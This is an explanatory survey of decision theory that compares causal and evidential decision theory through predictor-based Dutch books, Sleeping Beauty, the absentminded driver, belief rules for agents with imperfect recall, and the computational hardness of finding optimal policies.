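But Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller can foresee it, because they assume that the buyer has no source of randomness that she cannot predict. Schwarz accepts that no choice or state of indecision is then stable. He suggests that refusing is intuitively still better than buying, or that rationality may give no guidance in such a case. In an earlier post, he wrote that he was not sure what to say about such decisions. The first suggestion would solve the problem, but it needs a justification. The obvious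 one, that whichever box the buyer chooses will probably be empty, is the reason an evidential decision theorist would give.

This approach works better against one of Ahmed's own Dutch books, which Schwarz examines in *A dutch book against CDT?*. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if a predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if it did not. She may then bet that the prediction was accurate, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. She trusts the predictor, so she will bet. If she presses the button and then bets, she loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was.

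Ahmed points out that CDT tells her to press if she starts out thinking that the predictor probably expected it. Schwarz replies that her starting beliefs should not decide the matter, because they will change as she deliberates. If she settles on not pressing, she will expect to win 50 cents, and this choice still looks best once she has made it. It is also better than the other two stable outcomes, which are worth −$0.50 and $0. A version of CDT that selects the best stable outcome therefore avoids the loss, but a version that accepts any stable choice might not. The repair succeeds in Ahmed's game because the game has a good stable choice, which the sale lacks.

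### Choosing a whole policy

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider what they call policy-CDT. Under it, the buyer chooses on Monday the plan he would most like to commit to, then follows it on Tuesday even though nothing binds him. He can plan to pay the fee, buy B1, buy B2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is always 20 cents better than paying the fee, so he never pays it.

This removes the guaranteed loss but leaves the expected one. The seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so at least one plan to buy a box still looks profitable. The buyer therefore refuses the fee, buys a box on Tuesday and loses 25 cents on average, five cents more than the fee.

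He would do better to judge his plans from a time before the prediction, but it is hard to say which time he should use. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. If policy-CDT judges plans from just before her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday she can still influence the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would take both boxes. A causal decision theorist will find it hard to accept that a decision about a peppermint changes how many boxes she should take.

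They raise a similar difficulty by letting the buyer's wife decide whether to pay on Monday. The couple share money, beliefs and a decision theory, so if they follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents. It is unclear whether policy-CDT should treat their two choices as parts of one plan.

Spencer considers a related defense of CDT in Two Rooms, where the agent settles for $35 instead of entering a room with a $40 envelope. If she could choose now among plans covering both stages, she would enter that room, because a plan to go in and take a box would look best. Spencer rejects this defense because the agent can now choose only between the two doors. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) develops a form of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way. Rothfus shows that this theory satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Two Rooms but not in every case.

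Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* shows that the power to choose a whole plan can even make an agent poorer. An opaque box contains $100 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and a second box is empty. The agent may also toss a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee. Afterwards she takes one of two bets on the prediction. The first wins $25 if the prediction was right and loses $75 if it was wrong. The second wins $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses $25 if it was right.

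If she makes the two choices separately, she can take one box and then bet that the prediction was right, for a total of $125. She can't settle on the same pair as a single plan, because once she expected to follow it, she would believe that the opaque box was full, and taking both boxes while betting against the predictor would look worth $175. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, which is worth $75 on average. Anyone who wants to replace single acts with plans has to allow for predictors who respond to the change.

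### Refusing to settle on one probability

The proof that a causal decision theorist buys a box assumes that he has a single probability for each prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that he might instead hold several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and another on which B2 is probably empty. Under the maxmin rule, he values each option using the set that gives it the lowest value, then takes the option he values most. If each box has only a 25% chance of containing money on its worst set, he values buying either one at −$0.25, so he buys neither.

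He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so is $1,000 better under every set of probabilities, including the worst one.

This repair also protects him if the seller raises the prize. Suppose the lowest probability he considers for each box containing money equals the seller's chance of being wrong. His worst-case estimate of his profit then equals her expected loss, so any prize large enough to make him buy makes the sale unprofitable for her. The protection is weaker if he has ruled out probabilities that low.

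Borchert (2023), in *Unspecific Evidence and Normative Theories of Decision*, uses the Frustrater to argue for reasoning this way. Evidence can support a conditional probability without supporting an unconditional one. Suppose a box holds many coloured balls, including exactly three blue ones, and one of the blue balls has a red spot. If someone draws a blue ball, the chance of a red spot is one third. But nobody can say how likely a red spot is before learning the colour. Similarly, a predictor's record may show how often a chosen box is empty without showing how likely a box is to be empty before anyone has chosen.

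If so, a rational agent lacks the probabilities that CDT requires, and CDT doesn't tell her to take a box. One could object that every precise set of probabilities would favour one of the boxes, so the envelope must be the wrong choice. Borchert replies that this relies on a bad principle. For example, one option might pay $99 for certain, while two others each pay $100 in a different one of two possible states and nothing in the other. The safe option can still be the sensible choice, because although one of the alternatives beats it in each state, neither beats it in both.

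Declining to use a single probability is not enough to permit taking the envelope or refusing to buy. A different rule, E-admissibility, lets an agent take any option that comes out best on at least one of her sets of probabilities, but neither of these options ever does. Maxmin can permit them, but Borchert acknowledges that it sometimes leads people to turn down new information, which many regard as a serious flaw.

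Borchert also argues that it's unfair to blame CDT when an agent with unjustified probabilities loses money. He challenges critics to describe a case in which the agent's precise probabilities are justified and remain stable as she deliberates, and the safe option is still the only rational one. If evidence can be unspecific, this is a serious defence of CDT. It is less helpful to someone designing an agent that always assigns precise probabilities, because other people can still take that agent's money.

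Solomon keeps precise probabilities but makes the agent averse to risk, so she gives less weight to better outcomes. In Solomon's example, a probability p gets weight p². With this weighting, if the predictor in the Frustrater is right 90% of the time, the agent's deliberation settles when she is about 85% confident that she will take the envelope.

With the same weighting, a buyer who thinks each box has an even chance of containing $3 values each box at 0.25 × $3, or 75 cents, and refuses to buy. Risk aversion therefore makes him harder to exploit, but the seller can still profit by raising the prize above $4 if she predicts his choice correctly more than 75% of the time.

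### Giving up two boxes

The remaining response is to accept that the sale refutes CDT and adopt a theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem. EDT is the obvious candidate, but it has well-known difficulties, and even some one-boxers reject it. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that several rival one-boxing theories also imply that the buyer should keep his dollar, so the sale supports all of them over CDT, not just EDT.

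Someone can also reject the usual argument for taking both boxes but accept its conclusion. The argument relies on causal dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if the first does better however the things she can't affect turn out. Spencer and Wells think this principle is false, but they still defend taking both boxes because they think rational choice should be guided by what is actually best.

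Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* also restricts the dominance principle. He argues that an agent should use EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence already determine her act, use CDT on the opposite assumption, and average the two results, weighted by how likely she thinks each assumption is. He designed this rule for other cases of Ahmed's and doesn't claim that it solves the Frustrater.

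### A game that costs evidential decision theorists money

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which followers of EDT predictably earn less than followers of one kind of CDT. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to a player, who announces "Up" or "Down". A demon hears this and guesses how the coin landed. Before the toss, it predicted almost perfectly what the player would say for each result. The player's winnings are:

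| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". The theories differ after tails. If the demon expected "Up" then too, the announcement "Up" tells it nothing and "Down" surprises it, so it guesses at random either way. If it expected "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. This gives the following averages after tails:

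| | Demon expected "Up" | Demon expected "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Player says "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Player says "Down" | 22 | 44 |

An evidential decision theorist assumes that the demon predicted correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and chooses "Down". Orthodox CDT has no agreed successor for such cases, and Weatherson identifies four families of causal theory. One makes the same comparison as EDT, another permits either answer, and a third makes the answer depend on what the player was first inclined to do. The fourth, which includes a theory of Gallow's, adds up each row and recommends "Up", since 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44.

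The evidential decision theorist gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always says "Up", so the demon always guesses at random and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. Her advantage comes mostly from the prize of 400 after heads, which plays no part in the choice after tails. If that prize were below 60, the evidential decision theorist would earn more, although neither player would choose differently.

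Weatherson concludes that supporters of EDT can't argue for it by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. He also defends an earlier case by Ian Wells, in which a follower of EDT pays at the first stage to restrict her choice at the second. Ahmed had objected that the comparison is unfair because followers of EDT and CDT expect different things of their later selves. Weatherson answers that the same complaint would apply to Newcomb's problem but can't apply to his own game, where both players have the same beliefs when they see tails.

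Weatherson's game doesn't defeat Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument, because they don't judge theories by average winnings. The evidential decision theorist in the game never pays to avoid her own later choice, and she never ends up with less than she brought. She would have liked to commit herself to "Up" before the toss, but she then learns how the coin landed, so an event separates her earlier and later points of view, as Oesterheld and Conitzer require. The game does undermine any inference that EDT is true because CDT fails. Anyone who bases that inference on a Dutch book also has to answer the one that Conitzer built against EDT in 2015, using an agent who loses her memory.

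## Choosing without knowing which moment it is

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer gets into trouble because someone has predicted his choice. An agent who forgets can get into similar trouble without a predictor. If she faces the same decision twice and cannot remember whether she has already faced it, her choice now is evidence about her choice at the other time but does not cause it. She also needs a belief about which of the two moments she is in, and philosophers have argued about such beliefs for more than twenty years.

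### Sleeping Beauty

The usual example is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails. After each awakening they give her a drug that makes her forget it, and she can't tell from the room what day it is. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

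Halfers answer 1/2 because that was her credence on Sunday and she has learned nothing since. She already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

Halfers also disagree among themselves about what Beauty should think if someone then tells her it is Monday. An ordinary halfer initially assigns 1/2 to Monday after heads, 1/4 to Monday after tails and 1/4 to Tuesday after tails. Ruling out Tuesday raises her credence in heads to 1/2 ÷ 3/4, or 2/3. A double halfer keeps her credence in heads at 1/2, while a thirder raises hers from 1/3 to 1/2.

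### The absentminded driver

The Sleeping Beauty problem asks only what Beauty should believe. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein described a related problem that also requires a decision. A man driving home has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Arbital's wiki entry *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* relates the case to Newcomb's problem because the driver's two decisions are correlated, although here the correlation comes only from his poor memory.

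Before he sets out, he can compare plans. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1, but he can do better by randomising. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He takes the second exit with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps him only because he forgets. An agent who acts alone and remembers everything can always do as well as possible without randomising, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

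Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned always to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth only 1. He is tempted to abandon his plan, although he knew all along that he would reach an exit. If he gives in every time, he leaves at the first exit and gets nothing.

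### Two rules for belief

A theory that says what the driver should do on the road needs a rule for his beliefs about where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein proposed two such rules, which they called "consistency" and "z-consistency". Oesterheld and Conitzer call them generalised thirding (GT) and generalised double halfing (GDH).

Both rules start from the agent's policy, written μ, and from an information set I, which is a group of moments that she can't tell apart. Under GT, her probability for being at a particular moment h in I is

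P(h | μ, I) = P(h | μ) / Fr(I | μ).

Here P(h | μ) is the probability, judged in advance, that she reaches h. Fr(I | μ) is the expected number of times she is in I, which is the sum of P(h | μ) over every moment h in I.

GDH starts from whole histories, meaning complete ways for the situation to unfold. If a history z passes through I at least once, its probability is

P(z | μ, I) = P(z | μ) / P(I | μ),

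where P(I | μ) is the probability of being in I at least once. Histories that never pass through I get probability zero. The agent then divides each remaining history's probability equally among the moments in I that it contains.

Each of Beauty's three possible awakenings has an advance probability of 1/2, and she can expect 1.5 awakenings, so GT gives each one 1/3. GDH gives heads and tails 1/2 each, then splits the tails half equally between the two tails awakenings. If she learns that it is Monday, her information set shrinks to the two Monday awakenings. Each history contains one of them, so GDH still gives heads 1/2.

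The rules also give different probabilities for which exit the driver is at. If he continues two thirds of the time, he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. GT then gives a probability of 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second, while GDH gives 2/3 and 1/3.

### Four ways to drive home

The driver also has to decide what his current choice implies about what he does at the other exit. According to CDT, he should hold his behaviour there fixed, whereas according to EDT, he should assume that he does the same thing at both exits.

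If a driver who follows CDT and uses GT expects to continue with probability p at the other exit, he assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit and p/(1 + p) to being at the second.

- **Continuing** from the first exit takes him to the second, where he will get 1 with probability p and 4 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3p. Continuing from the second exit gets him 1. Overall, continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).
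- **Exiting** is worth 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, or 4p/(1 + p) overall.

Continuing and exiting are equally good when 4 − 2p = 4p, which gives p = 2/3. If he expected to continue less often than this, continuing would look better, and if he expected to continue more often, exiting would. So he settles on continuing with probability 2/3, which was also the best plan before he left.

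A driver who combines EDT with GDH reaches the same choice more directly. Every history passes the first exit, so finding himself at an exit rules none of them out. If he assumes that he will continue with probability q at both exits, the policy is worth 4q − 3q², the same as when he planned at home, so he also chooses q = 2/3.

A driver who combines EDT with GT chooses the wrong probability of continuing. He bases his beliefs about where he is on his usual probability p, then considers continuing with probability q at this exit and any later one. The expected value of doing so is 4q − 3q² if he is at the first exit and 4 − 3q if he is at the second. Weighted by his GT beliefs, the best q satisfies 4 − 6q − 3p = 0. He has no reason to change his usual probability only if q = p, which gives p = 4/9. Judged in advance, this policy has an expected value of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared with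 4/3 for the best policy.

He exits too often because he counts the second exit twice, once as a place he will reach later and again as a place where he may already be. If he instead recalculated his beliefs for every q he considered, he would choose a q of about 0.53 and earn about 1.28, which is still less than he could have earned.

Combining CDT with GDH produces the opposite mistake, though a smaller one. The driver gives the second exit too little weight, so he continues too often.

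| Decision theory and belief rule | Chance of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GDH | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GT | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| CDT with GDH | about 0.74 | about 1.32 |

Whether the two successful pairings agree depends on how one states the theories. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz finds that combining halfing or thirding with CDT or EDT leads to four different solutions. He draws lessons from this about how to formulate CDT and how to interpret a decision to randomise.

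### When the view from inside permits the best plan

Designers can make software forget according to exact rules, which people rarely do. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when its human driver makes a serious error, and that is not allowed to store information about that driver for privacy reasons. One program can also run in many places at once, with each copy lacking information the others have.

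Oesterheld and Conitzer studied such agents in a 2022 working paper, *Can de se choice be ex ante reasonable in games of imperfect recall?*, and restated its main results in later papers with other researchers. For CDT with GT, the working paper gives an exact test of which policies the agent can be content with while expecting to follow them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states that a policy passes this test if and only if its advance value has no upward slope in the direction of any action, meaning that making an action slightly more likely does not bring a gain in proportion to the change.

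For the driver, under CDT and GT, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). Multiplying this by 1 + p, the number of exits he expects to reach, gives 4 − 6p, the slope of the plan's value before he left home, 4p − 3p². The two agree in this way because GT weights each moment by how often he can expect to be there, which is also how often a small change of policy would take effect there.

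At the best policy, no slope leads upward, so CDT with GT always permits it. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved this in 1997.

EDT with GDH is a stricter test. The agent compares every mixture of actions at her current information set while holding fixed what she does at the others. Her choice at an information set cannot affect whether she ever reaches it, so under GDH she ranks these mixtures as she would have in advance.

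Tewolde and colleagues credit the 2022 paper with showing that every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT with GDH, and that every policy stable under EDT with GDH is also stable under CDT with GT. If no history takes the agent through the same information set twice, exactly the same policies are stable under both pairings.

### Stable policies that are not the best

A stable policy can be a bad one. In Conitzer's game with three awakenings and two buttons, suppose the volunteer presses Right with probability p each time, independently of the other days. From the payments in that game, her expected pay in dollars is

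200 + 300p − 1,200p² + 800p³.

The best policy is to press Right about 15% of the time, which earns her about $221 on average. CDT with GT permits this policy, but it also permits always pressing Right, which earns only $100, and pressing Right about 85% of the time, which earns about $79 and is the worst policy available. It permits the worst policy because the slope of the average payoff is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

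EDT with GDH rejects both bad policies, because all three awakenings belong to one information set and the agent compares every policy for it. She can still choose badly if there are two information sets. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, she chooses L, C or R, and if she chooses L, she makes the same choice again without knowing it is her second time. If she reaches the next stage, she chooses X or Y. She receives 5 for choosing L, then R, then X; 1 for choosing R immediately and then Y; and nothing otherwise.

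Her best policy, worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25, is to choose L or R with equal probability and then X. Suppose she instead habitually chooses R and then Y, which is worth 1. R is her best first choice if she will choose Y afterwards, and Y is better than X if she always starts with R. To reach the better policy, she would have to change both choices together, but each calculation considers changing only one.

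These results also require the agent to be able to randomise. A driver who can't has no stable policy under CDT with GT, because whether he expects to continue or exit, the other option looks better. The buyer of the two boxes faces the same instability, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their version of CDT works badly when randomising is impossible.

### Bets that punish the wrong pairing

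Someone can make money from an agent who combines a decision theory with the wrong beliefs. Christopher Hitchcock, a philosopher, published a Dutch book in 2004 that works against halfers who follow CDT. The bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another at each awakening:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 |
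| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT thinks all these bets are fair, so she would accept them all for a tiny bonus. A thirder who follows CDT refuses the bets offered during the experiment, because she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads.

As Conitzer recounts, Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out in 2008 that a halfer who follows EDT refuses the bets too. She assumes that if the coin landed tails, she accepts on both days and loses 20. Accepting is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

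The philosopher Rachael Briggs generalised this in 2010. Thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT both accept a bet exactly when a certain sum is positive. Each possible world adds to the sum its probability before the experiment, multiplied by the number of awakenings in it and by what one bet would pay there. The number of awakenings affects the thirder's credences and how much the halfer expects to win or lose. Briggs proved that anyone who bets this way is immune to Dutch books, as long as she has the same information at every awakening. A thirder who follows EDT counts the number of awakenings twice, and Briggs found a Dutch book against her.

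Conitzer proved that in every game of a kind he calls additive, a thirder who follows CDT at each awakening gets the highest expected pay that any policy could give her. In additive games, Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she later knows, and each action changes her total pay by an amount that doesn't depend on her other actions. The result holds even if she has different information at different awakenings.

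The proof adds up what each awakening contributes to her expected pay, weighted by the probability of the coin result that leads to it. Among awakenings she can't tell apart, a thirder's credences are proportional to those same probabilities, so she gives each one the weight it has in the total.

A halfer who follows CDT can fail in a simple additive game. Suppose Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads, and Right pays 2 at each awakening if it landed tails. She values Left at 1.5 and Right at 1, so she presses Left and earns 1.5 on average. Always pressing Right would earn her 2 on average (0.5 × 2 × 2).

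Conitzer's result also implies that ordinary bets can't be combined into a Dutch book against the thirder. She can refuse every bet and lose nothing, so accepting bets that guarantee a loss is never her best option. This protection doesn't extend to non-additive games. If every payment in the three-awakening game were $200 lower, she would break even by always pressing Left and lose $100 for certain by always pressing Right. As a causal decision theorist, she could still settle on Right.

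### White, black and grey rooms

Conitzer built his Dutch book against EDT by dropping Briggs's requirement that Beauty always have the same information. In his version she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and, as usual, forgets Monday. A fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and a second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour.

Suppose she wakes in a white room. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Halfers and thirders should agree that each possibility has probability 1/3, because each sequence contains two awakenings and exactly one white room. The probability that the second coin landed "opposite" is therefore 2/3.

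The bookie offers two kinds of bet:

- Before the experiment, a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey".
- In every white or black room, but never in a grey one, a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

Everyone accepts Sunday's bet, which is worth 1 on average. In the white room, a causal decision theorist expects the other bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22. It costs 24, so she refuses.

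An evidential decision theorist reasons that the white and black rooms are alike in every way that matters, so if she accepts in one she would accept in the other. If the coin landed "opposite", she accepts twice and gains 18. If it landed "grey", she accepts once and loses 24. Accepting is worth 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts, and she does the same in a black room. In the end she loses 2 whatever happens:

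| | Second coin "grey" | Second coin "opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | +18 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

She counts what she would gain in black rooms but not what she would lose there. Accepting in a black room loses money only if the black room comes on Monday and a grey one follows, and she ignores that sequence because waking in a white room rules it out.

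Beauty could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable. If we saw Kim being kind to a person on her left, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right. He adds that the Dutch book only has to work in some versions of the story, such as one where a brain examination has shown Beauty that colour has no influence on her decisions. The bookie still wins if she is only 99% sure that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

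Yet later joint work uses the restriction that Conitzer rejected. In Tewolde and colleagues' definition, an EDT agent treats her choice as evidence only about other visits to the same information set. White and black rooms belong to different sets, so she would value the bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuse it. This explains how EDT with GDH can permit every ex ante optimal policy even though Conitzer had found a Dutch book against EDT. The favourable result applies only to this narrower version of EDT. People can't rely on it if they think similar choices are evidence about each other wherever they occur, which is a natural reason to be an evidential decision theorist.

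The Dutch book also works without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If they follow EDT, they lose money together in the same way. He admits that a loss by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one, since rational players can do badly together in a prisoner's dilemma. But unlike the players in that game, the two women want the same thing.

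He also suggests that a supporter of EDT could limit it to cases like Newcomb's problem, where the agent's choice is evidence about a prediction and not about other similar choices. He doubts that anyone could make this distinction coherently.

### Can winnings show what Beauty should believe?

Conitzer doesn't think the success of thirders in additive games settles the original puzzle in their favour, because payoffs can be misleading. He was partly responding to James Shaw, who had designed a game in 2013 in which thirders appear to choose badly.

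In Shaw's game, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two after tails, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right on Monday. Always pressing Left pays $250 on average, and always pressing Right pays $200. But suppose she is a thirder who follows CDT and assumes that she presses the same button at all her other awakenings. Whether that button is Left or Right, she calculates that pressing Right now is worth $20 more than pressing Left.

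The same kind of failure occurs in Conitzer's three-awakening game, where nobody disputes what Beauty should believe. Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. If it lands heads, Beauty plays the three-awakening game, and if it lands tails, she gets $100 each time she presses Left. With correct beliefs, she presses Right. If she swapped the probabilities of heads and tails, she would press Left and earn more on average, but nobody would say that this made her beliefs correct.

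To get a cleaner test, Conitzer imagines a Beauty who cares only about the immediate future and receives her reward at once, in chocolate. She would have no reason to coordinate her choices across awakenings. But he suspects that under such extreme conditions, we would learn little more from a decision problem than from the original question about belief.

### Recent arguments on both sides

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. A bet that increases her wealth by 50% on heads and reduces it by 40% on tails has a positive expected value, but one win and one loss leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had. If she keeps staking everything on such bets, her wealth will almost certainly shrink towards nothing.

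Abramowitz's Beauty instead uses the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. Each time she wakes, she stakes a share b of her wealth on tails at even odds. Before the experiment, she wants to maximise

½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b),

because she bets twice if the coin lands tails. As a thirder who has just woken, she wants to maximise

⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b).

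This formula is two thirds of the other, so both are highest at the same stake, b = 1/3, and she has no reason to change her plan.

Abramowitz also proves that a thirder who accepts only bets she expects to grow her wealth is immune to Dutch books, while a halfer is not. On Sunday, the bookie can offer the halfer a bet that doubles her wealth on tails and costs her slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each awakening, he offers a bet that increases her wealth by half on heads and costs her slightly less than a third of it on tails. She accepts every bet and ends up slightly poorer after heads and about 11% poorer after tails.

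These results support the earlier ones more than they challenge them. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so if Beauty's payoff is the logarithm of her wealth, she is playing an additive game. Conitzer's theorem then already implies that a thirder who follows CDT does best. Abramowitz's halfer judges each bet separately, as CDT recommends. A halfer who followed EDT would count the loss on tails twice, which leads to the same test the thirder uses, so she would be safe too.

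Abramowitz also argues that a rational Beauty would refuse the bets in Hitchcock's Dutch book, since repeated bets of a fixed size eventually bankrupt anyone with limited money. A poor bettor would refuse them, but by the Kelly criterion a rich one would accept each bet for a very small bonus, because her stake would be a tiny part of her wealth.

Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, defends halfing in both the original puzzle and a version with a quantum coin. Zhang thinks counting awakenings confuses an outcome's weight with its probability. If a game pays 1 for heads and 2 for tails, a third of the winnings come from heads in the long run, but the coin is still fair.

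Zhang also answers one of Elga's arguments for thirding. Elga imagined that the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, after the first awakening. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, he argued, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because nobody has tossed the coin yet. Her credence before learning the day must therefore have been 1/3. Zhang replies that knowing the toss is still to come gives Beauty extra information, which she lacks if the toss takes place on Sunday. In the original puzzle, according to Zhang, learning that it is Monday should raise her credence in heads to 2/3.

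Zhang adds that CDT is the wrong theory for Sleeping Beauty, so thirders are open to a Dutch book. This fits Briggs's finding that thirders who follow EDT can be made to lose. But Zhang's own position is also open to a Dutch book, because Zhang rejects double halfing. Draper and Pust devised one that works against halfers whose credence changes when they learn that it is Monday, whichever decision theory they follow.

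For example, a bookie could offer Beauty Hitchcock's Sunday bet, which wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. On Monday he tells her what day it is and offers a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. If she now gives heads a probability of 2/3, this bet looks fair too, and by taking both she loses 5 however the coin landed. A double halfer still gives heads a probability of 1/2, so she refuses the Monday bet.

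## How hard it is to compute a good choice under imperfect recall

Under the right pairing of decision theory and belief rule, a forgetful agent has no reason to abandon the ex ante optimal policy. Finding that policy took a line of algebra for the absentminded driver, but it may be infeasible for any computer in larger problems. The difficulty depends partly on which decision theory the agent follows.

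### Policies as polynomials

In the two-stage game from Tewolde and colleagues (L, C or R, then X or Y), the agent gets 5 for L, then R, then X, and 1 for choosing R immediately and then Y. If l, r, x and y are her probabilities of choosing L, R, X and Y, her expected payoff is

5lrx + ry.

In every game of this kind, the expected payoff is a polynomial with one term for each ending. Each term is the ending's payoff multiplied by the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. The ex ante optimal policy is the point where this polynomial is highest. An agent who remembers everything can find that point quickly by working backwards from her last decision, but a forgetful agent can't, because she has to use the same probability at several moments.

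The translation also works in reverse. The polynomial 3x²y − 2xz, for example, becomes a game in which a fair coin picks one of the two terms. If it picks the first, the agent makes two choices governed by x and one governed by y, and she receives 6 if she takes the designated action every time. If it picks the second, she makes one choice governed by x and one governed by z, and she loses 4 if she takes the designated action both times. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because each term comes up half the time. A method that solved every forgetful agent's problem would therefore also maximise any polynomial over probabilities, a task mathematicians already knew to be hard.

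### Finding the best policy

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. A yes-or-no question is in NP if someone can check a proposed proof of "yes" that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, though nobody has proved this.

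Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1992 that planning for a forgetful agent is NP-hard. Tewolde and colleagues use 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, in one of their proofs. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

In the game built from a 3SAT formula, chance picks a clause and asks the agent about its three variables in turn. She sees which variable each question concerns but forgets the earlier questions, and she wins 1 if her answers satisfy the clause. She must treat each variable the same way wherever it appears, so she can be certain of winning only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. Randomising doesn't help, because every set of answers she might give would have to satisfy the clause. A fast method for finding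 her best policy would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

The problem stays hard even if the agent accepts a slightly worse policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, note that it is NP-complete to decide whether an agent can reach a target payoff or must fall short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below one eighth of the range of payoffs. The 3SAT game suggests where the one eighth comes from. If every clause has three different variables, random answers satisfy seven eighths of the clauses on average, so the difficulty is in satisfying the rest.

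### What EDT and CDT ask of a lone agent

An agent in the middle of a game chooses only what to do now, which might seem easier to compute than a whole policy. The two pairings that permit the best policy, EDT with generalised double halfing (GDH) and CDT with generalised thirding (GT), also permit others. Tewolde and colleagues call a policy an equilibrium under a pairing if the agent never has a reason to depart from it.

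In an equilibrium under EDT with GDH, the agent's mixture of actions at each information set must be the best one given what she does at the others. If the game has only one information set, this mixture is the best policy overall, so finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding the best policy. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues used such games to show that, under a standard assumption, no method can approximate these equilibria in time polynomial in the game's size and the accuracy required.

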